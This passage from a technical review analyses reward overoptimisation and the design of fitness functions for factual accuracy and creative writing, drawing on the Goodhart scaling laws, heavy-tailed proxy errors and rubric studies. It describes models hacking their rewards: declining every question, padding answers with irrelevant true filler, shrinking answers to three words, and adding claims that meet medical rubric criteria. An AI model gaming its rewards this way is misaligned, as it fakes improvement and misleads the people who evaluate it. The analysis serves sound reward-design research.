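Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a fixed reward model with six billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement and called its score the "gold" reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

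They did this in two ways. Best-of-n draws n replies to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was RL with PPO. To measure how far each had moved from the original model, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone, as log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold reward, measured from the original model's average, fitted these curves:

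- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- RL: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where optimisation has produced no net gain. The RL curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and rises and falls more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then used it to correctly predict the results up to n = 60,000.

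The regression formula on its own can't produce such a curve, because in it the gold reward never falls as the proxy rises. Gao and colleagues link regressional failure to a, which sets the initial slope, and attribute the decline, governed by b, mostly to extremal failure. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty in the RL runs had much the same effect on gold reward as stopping early.

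The gold reward also comes from a model. If that model shares an error with the proxies, such as scoring flattery too highly, exploiting the error counts as a real improvement in these experiments. The curves therefore don't measure the gap between the gold model and what people want.

### What later studies confirm and revise

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It found that the RL curve also fit these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward.

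*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) explains why the early rise follows the square root of KL. It assumes that the true rewards of possible replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality then limits the gain of any model whose KL is at most K to K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

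They also derive a second ceiling from the data behind the proxy. With M comparisons, the gain is at most:

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt, which roughly reflects how much comparisons made for one prompt help with another. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise the ceiling and risks overoptimisation. More data raises the ceiling slowly. With p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second ceiling by about a quarter.

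Aouad and colleagues tested the data part with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to four billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward from up to 8,192 replies per prompt closely followed √(log M). For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, so the experiment is better evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact square root. They reweighted and selected replies from a fixed model rather than training one.

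In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to do creative writing. Their method, online DPO, has the model write two stories for a prompt, asks a judge which is better, and makes the preferred story more likely relative to the other. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge rated the results on the Elo scale used in chess. In one run, with a four-billion-parameter judge that reasons before giving its verdict, the gold rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. Larger judges generally produced better writers, and Gao and colleagues also got better results with larger proxies.

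In other results, greater accuracy on a fixed set of stories did not always produce a better writer. One judge, with 79.2% agreement with gold on the set, trained a better writer than a later version of itself with 82.3%. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on the fixed set than verdict-only judges, but the verdict-only judges produced the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Accuracy on a fixed set is measured on existing replies, while the search creates new ones. However, the gold judge was also verdict-only and from the same model family, so it may have favoured writers trained by similar judges. In a small sample, a different judge preferred the stories from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive.

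Raychev and colleagues also found that loosening the pull towards the original model improved gold ratings across the range they tried. The best rating rose from 357 under the strongest pull to 1,122 under the weakest. This doesn't contradict the 2022 curves, because the recorded KL at those two points was only about 0.06 and 0.9, so the runs may still have been on the part of the curve where gold ratings rise with KL.

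### When a KL limit fails to protect the target

The inequality behind the square root requires extreme errors and rewards to be very rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Wealth and stock-market returns are common examples. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the proxy is heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

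The construction makes a model occasionally give a reply that the score greatly overrates. For some large t, it raises the probability of errors above t to 1/t. This increases the average error by at least about 1, since a share of 1/t gains at least t. The KL divergence from the original model is roughly (1/t) · log(1/P), where P is the original chance of exceeding t. If the errors are heavy-tailed, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

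The next table compares two kinds of error. The first exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and the second follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1.

| t | Share of replies with error above t | KL cost, heavy-tailed error | KL cost, bell-curve error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 500 |

If true quality is light-tailed, a model whose KL divergence from the original is near zero must have nearly the same average quality. The proxy can then rise without limit while the model gets no better, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

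They also prove a version for plain selection, which is closer to keeping the best candidates. Suppose the search accepts any candidate whose proxy score is above a threshold, and the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the expected quality of accepted candidates falls back to the overall average. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that when errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than quality, a higher proxy score goes with lower quality among the top scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a range of cases between these, from selection that remains useful to selection that does harm.

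Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails, though one was ambiguous on random text. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores, but the best one was very improbable, so using it 1% of the time would add about 13 units of KL while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, likewise had to make rewards heavy-tailed artificially for some of their tests. They prove that a stricter measure of divergence than KL does cap the proxy's growth, and that best-of-n can inflate a heavy-tailed proxy only slowly.

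Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation all the same. Their reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors that the open ones lack, a possibility that Kwa and colleagues leave open. But they think it more likely that errors depend on quality, whereas their reassuring theorems assume that the two are independent. They give an example in which errors average zero at every level of quality. Quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the judge is exact except for middling replies, those between −1 and +1, whose scores have an error of standard deviation 2. Very high scores then come mostly from middling replies, because only those can be badly overrated. As the threshold rises, expected quality approaches 1 instead of growing without bound. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the middling replies the better ones need less luck to pass, so it is 1.)

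Heavy tails are unlikely to be a problem for most fitness functions in weight search, because a count of right answers or a mark out of ten has a maximum, which rules out the catastrophic case. But a bounded score doesn't prevent the exploit in the earlier example, which had a proxy score of only 6. Averaging over many prompts doesn't help either if the exploit works on all of them.

### What KL means when the search moves weights

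In the theorems and curves above, K describes a change in the distribution of replies. A search over weights instead limits how far the weights move, through the noise scale and the learning rate. Weight changes of the same size can leave replies almost unchanged or alter them completely.

Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation even between RL and best-of-n, because RL used far more KL for the same gain. They point out that a change unrelated to the reward can add KL without affecting either score, while a well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. Dailey and colleagues' analysis showed that nearly all of an ES step is unrelated to the score, so an ES run might build up KL with little optimisation. Even if ES follows a curve of the same shape, there is no reason to expect the same constants.

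When the candidates are altered models, the formula log n − (n − 1)/n measures how far the choice of candidate departs from a random pick, rather than how far the chosen model's replies depart from the original's. For the best of 5,000 candidates, it gives 7.5. The square-root bound is still useful with this measure. If true accuracy varies across candidates in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner of 5,000 can be at most 2 × √(2 × 7.5), or about 7.8 points, better than the average candidate. ES can go further because it starts each round from the new weights.

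A usable measure of reply-level KL needs the probabilities that the models assign when sampling. Under greedy decoding, a model gives one reply to each prompt with certainty, so the divergence between two models on that prompt is either zero or infinite. A designer could subtract the sampled KL from each candidate's score, as in RL, but that would keep the model close to the original only on prompts like those in the batch.

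### Is any proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy could never mislead. Write J₁ for a model's expected true reward and J₂ for its expected proxy reward. The pair is hackable if there are two models, π and π′, such that:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair if the set under consideration contains two models where the proxy scores one higher and the true reward scores the other higher. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

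Their example is a robot that can clean any of three equally important rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen changes the count by at most one room, which is never enough to reverse a preference. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen.

That robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that once a model can choose actions with any probability, an unhackable proxy must either rank all models exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. The same holds among only the models that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a model visits each situation and takes each action. If two linear functions increase in different directions, there is always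 a step that raises one and lowers the other.

By contrast, any finite set containing at least two models that behave differently has some useful unhackable proxy. A weight-search population of 30 is finite, but the theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, not that the designer's score is one. The population also changes every round, and ES moves to weights that match none of its candidates.

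The negative theorem also doesn't apply exactly, because it assumes that the probabilities in each situation can vary independently, whereas a network's weights tie them together. But the geometric argument still holds for small steps. At the current weights, the proxy and the target each have a direction of steepest increase. Unless the two directions coincide, some small perturbations raise the proxy and lower the target. If the directions are 45° apart, a quarter of the small random perturbations that raise the proxy also lower the target.

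A small step in the proxy's direction still improves the target if the angle between that direction and the target's is less than 90°. ES approximates that step by averaging, so it can make progress on a hackable score as long as the angle stays small. Skalse and colleagues accept that hackability by no means guarantees hacking and that their definition may be too strict. The definition counts any disagreement between proxy and target, including cases that no search would reach.

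*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking more practically, relative to a base model. A good proxy correlates with the true reward on the base model's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the base model's. In the exploit example, if zero is the original model's quality, choosing from 1,000 candidates is hacking on average, but choosing from 100 is not, even though true quality has already passed its peak.

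## How can factual accuracy be scored?

A trivia question has a short reference answer, so a program or an LLM judge can mark each reply right or wrong. The designer still has to decide how to score "I don't know", and that choice affects whether the search produces a model that guesses.

### When does guessing pay?

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average. This is more than 0 only when:

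p > k/(1 + k)

The next table applies the rule to a model that can correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions without guessing and would get a quarter of the other 40 right by guessing.

| Penalty k | Answering pays above | Score if it guesses | Score if it declines the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 60 |

Plain accuracy is the case k = 0, where a guess can raise the score but never lower it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students who bluff in exams because a blank earns nothing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under plain accuracy even a random guess has a higher expected score than declining. They argue that adding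 separate tests for hallucination (confident falsehoods) won't fix this while the main benchmarks still penalise declining, and they want those benchmarks rescored.

They also explain why a search is likely to start from a model that guesses. Their theory predicts that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the pretraining data, the pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

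In weight search, the threshold matters even if the model cannot estimate its own confidence. A perturbation that makes the model decline a group of questions raises the score whenever it was getting fewer than k/(1 + k) of them right. If its accuracy on the whole batch is below that threshold, the model scores higher by refusing every question than by answering them all.

### Refusing too much

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained five published methods on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them the same way. One test used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that small models mostly can't answer. The table gives the results for the untrained model and two of the methods, FLAME and FAITH, along with scores per 100 questions calculated from those results.

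| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Score, k = 0 | Score, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 81.2% | 15.4% | 3.4 | −12.0 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 11.7% | 3.2 | −8.5 |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 4.9 | −90.2 |

FAITH scores highest on plain accuracy and by far the lowest with a penalty of 1. With that penalty, a model that declined every question would score 0 and beat all three, so a batch scored with a penalty needs enough questions the model can answer.

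KnowRL, another of the five methods, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. Subtracting a point from each outcome, which would not change an ES update, gives 1, −2 and 0. So k is 2, and answering scores better on average than declining only when confidence is above two thirds. In four of Amatya and colleagues' RL runs with this reward, the model was declining 97–100% of questions by the end. In a fifth, which combined preliminary supervised training with the lower of two learning rates, it declined about 0.2%. The reward favoured declining hard questions in all five runs, but the rest of the set-up determined whether the model ended up declining nearly every question.

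Leaving declined questions out of the calculation creates a different loophole, because a model can score higher by answering fewer questions. KnowRL's released model scored 5.7% on 500 SimpleQA questions by this measure, up from 2.0% for the model it started from, even though the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. The trained model declined 93% of the questions and attempted only 35.

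### Long answers

A biography or an explanation contains many statements, some true and some false, so the usual approach is to check them one by one. A language model splits the reply into separate claims, a search finds evidence for each, and another model decides whether the evidence supports it. If a reply makes T claims and the evidence supports F of them, its precision is F/T. VeriScore, a widely used version, extracts only verifiable claims and checks them against web search results.

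Scoring by precision rewards replies that say little. A reply whose only claim is correct scores 100%, while a detailed reply with 18 correct claims out of 20 scores 90%. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) sampled ten replies to each prompt and trained a model on the most precise one. Average precision across six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per reply fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

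A score should also account for recall, the share of the relevant facts that a reply includes. Nobody has a complete list of those facts, so VeriScore estimates recall by dividing the number of supported claims by a fixed target K, with a maximum of 1. K is usually the median number of claims in replies from the models under comparison. Amatya and colleagues found that the choice of K strongly affects the combined precision and recall score. For the same biographies by the untrained model, the score was 0.44 with K = 5 and 0.33 with K = 29.

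In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) build a checklist of facts for each prompt. They sample eight replies from the original model, check the claims against Wikipedia, and keep the important ones that Wikipedia supports. If a new reply states six of ten checklist facts correctly, contradicts one and omits three, its recall is 6/10 and its precision on the facts it attempted is 6/7. A separate reward model scores the truth of all the reply's claims, including those not on the checklist. Li and colleagues report that this gave a better balance of precision and recall than rewards based on precision alone, which consistently lowered recall. The recall score can't credit a candidate for a correct fact that never appeared in the original model's samples, however relevant it is.

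### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues combine three terms in one reward for RL:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when a reply makes no claims. The second term rewards detail, but each extra supported claim adds less than the last. W is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the reply to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ weight the last two terms. A reply without the required tags around its reasoning and answer gets −1, whatever it contains.

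Here is how the reward scores a short, perfect reply and a longer one with two errors, before the preference term:

| Reply | Precision | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 claims supported | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 18 of 20 claims supported | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 1.15 |

The longer reply scores higher even when λ is zero, because the added 1 lowers a short reply's score more. The judge can reverse this when μ is 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues use. If λ is zero and the judge prefers only the short reply, that reply scores 0.90 and the longer one stays at 0.86.

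If a new claim has probability q of being supported, adding it changes the expected first term from F/(T + 1) to (F + q)/(T + 2), which is an increase when q > F/(T + 1). With λ at zero, an extra claim therefore raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is higher than the reply's current score. For the four-claim reply, this is any claim that is more than 80% likely to be supported. Under ordinary precision, adding a claim could never raise the score of a perfect reply.

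The claims a model can add with the least risk of error are general truths that have little to do with the question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. The model identified him as an immigration attorney, added a disclaimer that it had no details, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The preference term is meant to discourage such replies.

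They tested the terms by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of them. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's reply to the original model's.

| Reward terms | Precision | Supported claims per reply | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
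| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Adding the detail term to precision raised both factual measures, precision and the number of supported claims, but made the replies worse. Chen and colleagues looked at the replies and found more general statements that were true but less relevant. A designer watching only those two measures would have chosen this reward. For their main model, Chen and colleagues chose precision and preference, so λ is zero and detail is encouraged only by the 1 in the denominator and the judge's preferences. They did not have people check the results, because checking one long reply by hand costs about $4.

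### Filler, format and brevity

Amatya and colleagues call true but irrelevant statements filler claims. They retrained a model with Chen and colleagues' reward and found that biographies with more filler tended to score higher. One prompt was for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model generated a disclaimer that it had no information about Suarez, followed by a statement that garden designers take account of climate and soil. The reply scored 0.93 on the precision term and 0 on relevance. Relevance can add at most 0.1, so it can't outweigh a precision term that high.

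This shows that filler raises the reward, but not that training on the reward produced more filler. Filler appeared in 36% of the retrained model's biographies, at the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for methods that gave long answers. The retraining also ran for only 400 steps, about a tenth as many as the original, and changed only a LoRA adapter. Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the original paper, so the result is weak evidence of what the full method can do.

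Across the four shared tests, none of the five methods clearly improved on the untrained model, apart from one small gain and one case in which the model was producing almost no text. This main result needs the same caution, because the training budgets were smaller than in the original papers and each method had only one run.

That case was FAITH, which was trained on short questions with short answers. Its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. It had the highest precision of all, 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model, but averaged 0.4 supported claims per biography. The supervised training before RL caused most of the shortening, since the replies were already three words long when RL began. A search that selected for precision would still have kept this model.

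A format requirement can also prevent a reward from measuring accuracy. When Amatya and colleagues used Chen and colleagues' reward to score long replies from the untrained model, the average was exactly −1 because the replies lacked the required tags. A weight search starting from such a model would first select for tags, and its scores would not reflect accuracy until some candidates produced them. Chen and colleagues avoid this with supervised training on the format before RL.

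An obvious fix is to count only claims that are both supported and relevant. This lowered the precision of long answers by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on more general questions. But the language model that checked relevance rejected too many claims. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of claims by hand. Where their labels matched, they agreed with the model on 99% of the claims it had kept but only 55% of those it had rejected. A fitness function that used this filter would often penalise a candidate for stating a relevant fact.

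### How reliable is the fact-checker?

The hand-labelled sample was also used to test VeriScore. Where the two researchers agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims it had accepted and 65% of those it had rejected. VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported when its search finds no evidence for it, even if the claim is true, which favours candidates that stick to well-documented facts.

The choice of evidence affected the scores more than the choice of training method. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the untrained model's precision fell from 35% to 14%, and the methods ranked in a different order. The claim extractor was also inconsistent. Running it twice on the same reply gave identical lists of claims less than half the time, so a search that uses it has noisy scores even with greedy decoding.

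*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far to trust each verdict by removing the evidence sentences most similar to the claim and running the checker again. If the verdict hardly changes, it probably didn't depend on the evidence, so it gets less weight. For the three checkers tested, verdicts that changed more were more often correct. *FARCA* then applies each verdict to the words that made the claim. ES can't do this because it scores whole models, but a fitness function could use the same weights when averaging the verdicts.

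Checking claims is also slow. VeriScore originally took about two minutes per reply, and Chen and colleagues reduced this to less than five seconds by running many steps in parallel on 32 high-end graphics chips. The Countdown run in the first section graded three million replies. Checking that many in sequence at five seconds each would take more than five months, so an ES run scored this way would need far fewer replies or many checkers working in parallel. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by doing all their evidence searches before training starts.

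### Rubrics that reward what is present

For specialised questions, designers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. A judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted share that it meets. A criterion can require the reply to include something, such as at least three symptoms, or to avoid something, such as medically incorrect statements.

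Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that presence criteria carried 90% of the weight in a sample of the medical rubrics they used for training. They suggest this is because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might be false or misleading.

They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on such rubrics with GRPO, then tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. For 200 prompts and 11 stages of training, they measured how changes in rubric scores went with changes in the claims that the model made. Comparing each prompt only with itself removes differences in difficulty between prompts. These are the correlations:

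| Criteria met | Total claims | Incorrect claims | Share of claims that are incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | +0.17 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Absence | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

Replies that met more presence criteria also tended to contain more incorrect claims, while those that met more absence criteria contained slightly fewer. The last column suggests that meeting more presence criteria went with more errors because those replies made more claims of every kind, and about the same share were wrong. The number of false statements may matter more to a patient than the share.

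These correlations are small, and Mahmoud and colleagues say they don't establish a cause. The researchers didn't change the balance of a rubric to see whether errors fell. But a separate comparison is consistent with the correlations. Three LLM judges rated HealthBench replies on a seven-point scale without seeing the rubrics. The trained model scored higher than the original on completeness (5.44 versus 4.60) but lower on factual correctness (4.36 versus 4.78).

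Absence criteria, like precision, need to be combined with some reward for content, because an empty reply contains no errors.

### Scoring whether a model knows what it knows

A penalty for wrong answers works best if the model can tell which answers are likely to be wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, the ES study from the first section, trains this ability directly. Each candidate gets every trivia question twice, in separate conversations, once to answer it and once to say only whether it knows the answer. Each pair of replies earns these points:

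| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 2 | 1 |
| Answer wrong | 0 | 1 |

If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, the model scores 2p on average if it says it knows the answer and 1 if it says it doesn't. Claiming knowledge therefore scores higher when p is above 50%, the same threshold as with a penalty of k = 1.

A response earns one point for a correct answer and one for an accurate self-report. The point for correctness is essential. In a run that rewarded only accurate self-reports, the model learned to answer every question with "I don't know" and to report, truthfully, that it didn't know. Its self-reports were nearly perfect, but its accuracy was close to zero. With a smaller learning rate, the same reward reduced accuracy less, from 43% to 36%.

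Measuring success takes some care, since a model that is usually right can look self-aware by always claiming to know. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model from late 2025, answered 92.7% of the trivia questions correctly, and its self-reports were accurate 90.7% of the time. Saying "yes" to everything would have been accurate 92.7% of the time. The study therefore uses a measure called d′:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(A)

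H is the proportion of right answers for which the model claims to know the answer, and A is the same proportion for wrong answers. Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The published figures imply that H is 97% and A is 88% for Gemini 3 Flash, which gives a score of 1.88 − 1.20 = 0.68. A model scores 0 if its claims are unrelated to whether its answers are right, and 2.5 or more if they separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

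The next table compares ES with two RL methods on two sizes of Qwen2.5. The questions come from TriviaQA, which also supplied the training data.

| Training | d′, 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy | d′, 3 billion parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 42.9% | 0.29 | 35.7% |
| PPO | 0.31 | 42.9% | 0.38 | 35.2% |
| GRPO | 0.70 | 42.8% | 0.87 | 35.0% |
| ES | 0.93 | 41.9% | 1.02 | 51.2% |

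The larger model did worse than the smaller one before training, so it may have known answers that it failed to give. Its jump in accuracy therefore probably doesn't come from new knowledge.

The gains in d′ carried over to situations outside the ES training. The smaller model first learned invented facts through ordinary supervised training, and ES training on real trivia then raised its d′ on those facts from 0.20 to 0.65. When the larger model had to choose whether to say "I don't know" in a single conversation, a format that ES never used, its choice matched its actual knowledge 78% of the time, up from 60%.

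Similar-sounding training goals did not have this effect. One method trained the smaller model to give a confidence that matched its average accuracy. The average mismatch fell from 80% to 8%, but d′ rose only from 0.20 to 0.43. A model that is right 80% of the time can match its average perfectly by always giving 80% as its confidence, but users then can't tell which answers are more likely to be right.

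However, d′ ignores how readily a model claims to know things in general, and the ES training also made the larger model much more willing to do so. On Natural Questions, a harder set not used in the training, its d′ rose from 0.34 to 0.84, which means it became better at separating what it knew from what it didn't, but the accuracy of its self-reports fell from 83% to 62%. Together with the model's accuracy on the questions, these figures imply that it had claimed to know the answer to about 8% of the questions it missed before training and about 41% afterwards. A designer who wants fewer false claims of knowledge would need to include harder questions in the batch or give the wrong-but-confident outcome a score below zero.

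## How can creative writing be scored?

A short story can't be checked against a correct answer, because two writers can take the same prompt in different directions and both write something good. Readers also disagree about which stories are good. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes human ratings of creative writing as expensive and slow, with low agreement between raters. However, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1982 study in which expert writers largely agreed when they ranked poems and prose.

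Quality also depends partly on the body of work as a whole. One story about a galactic empire may be excellent, but a model that answers every prompt with one is a poor writer. Scoring replies one at a time would miss this repetition.

### Four ways to put a number on a story

The simplest method compares the reply with a reference text. One such measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with or without gaps. When the texts are equally long, the score is the length of that series divided by the length of the text. For example, if the reference is "The old dog slept by the fire", then "The old dog slept by the door" shares six of the seven words and scores 0.86, although it changes the scene. "Near the hearth an elderly hound dozed" keeps the scene but scores 0.14, because it shares only "the". In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty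 and Dhillon (2026) wanted low ROUGE-L scores, because they used the measure to make sure that models had not copied the published passages they were imitating.

A reward model for stories learns from readers' choices. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns two stories' scores, r_A and r_B, into the chance that readers prefer A to B:

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

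If story A scores one point more than story B, the predicted chance that a reader prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices readers made as probable as possible. The trained model can then score a single story.

An LLM judge with a rubric needs instructions instead of training data. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a rubric for Chinese greetings that gives 30% of the weight to language, 30% to creativity, 15% each to emotion and cultural fit, and 10% to content. Each criterion gets 1 to 3 points, and a greeting passes if its weighted total is at least 2. A greeting with 3 for language, 1 for creativity and 2 for everything else totals exactly 2 and passes. If the reward is only pass or fail, making that greeting more creative does not increase its reward.

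In pairwise comparison, the judge decides which of two stories is better. Judges tend to favour a story for its position, such as coming first, so a careful designer asks twice with the order swapped. A population of 30 candidates has 435 pairs, so comparing every pair on 200 prompts in both orders would take 174,000 verdicts per round. Comparing each candidate's story with one from a fixed reference model takes 12,000, but the scores stop separating candidates once nearly all of them beat the reference.

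### LitBench

Fein and colleagues released LitBench in July 2025 to test how well these scorers predict readers' choices. They took stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts and vote on them. They paired stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with clearly more votes as better.

Votes also reflect a story's age and length, so Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs. Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so they kept only pairs in which the newer story won. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. The filters mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on over a million pairs without the length filter levelled off at 70% accuracy, and its scores strongly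 favoured longer stories.

| Scorer | Agreement with Reddit votes |
|---|---|
| Best reward models trained on LitBench | 78% |
| Trained model that reasons before its verdict | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without special training | 73% |
| GPT-4.1, without special training | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without special training | 58–60% |

All of these stories came from a forum of human writers, but a search has to score stories written by a model. Fein and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used their reward model to pick the best and worst for each prompt. They showed these pairs to 46 crowd-workers, who chose the story the reward model had picked as best 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same pairs.

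The reward model is therefore of some use for judging new stories, but less than the 78% suggests. The best and worst of 64 stories should also be easy to tell apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, these two are about four times as far apart as two random ones, so agreement on ordinary pairs was probably closer to the 50% expected by chance.

### WritingPreferenceBench

A judge can do well on many tests by spotting mistakes. Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to prevent this. Their test, WritingPreferenceBench, first appeared in October 2025 and has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of replies, all written by language models. They discarded replies with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators marked the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. They included a pair if the marks differed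 by at least one point and at least two of three annotators agreed on the better reply.

Fourteen general-purpose models acting as judges agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time on average, and seven reward models 58.2%. The average for reward models combines two different groups. Four that output a score directly averaged 52.7%. Three that write out their reasoning first averaged about 65%, and the best of them reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. (Ying and colleagues' abstract gives 81.8% for the whole group, but it is one model's English score.)

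Reasoning may not make judges more accurate. Among the general judges, models built for reasoning had no advantage, and in LitBench reasoning lowered accuracy. The judges in both tests date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. But a judge that is more accurate on a fixed set may not produce a better writer, as Raychev and colleagues found when they trained models against judges.

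Accuracy varied widely by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80% of English poems but only 35% of English scripts. Some of this variation is due to chance, because some genres have very few pairs. The percentages for English scripts are consistent with a set of 23 pairs, which would give a standard error of about 10 points. The lowest score of any reward model, 18.2% on Chinese poetry, appears to be two correct out of 11.

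### What can a search do with a judge that is right 54% of the time?

The answer depends on why the judge is wrong the other 46% of the time. Suppose first that its errors are random. Candidate A writes the better story on a share w of prompts, and the judge picks the better story with probability a. A then wins this share of the comparisons:

½ + (2a − 1)(w − ½)

Judging errors multiply A's true lead by 2a − 1. If A is better on 60% of prompts and the judge is right 53.9% of the time, A wins only 50.8% of comparisons. The next table shows how many comparisons, each on a different prompt, give A a 95% chance of coming out ahead.

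| Judge's accuracy | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 70 |
| 78% | 220 |
| 73% | 320 |
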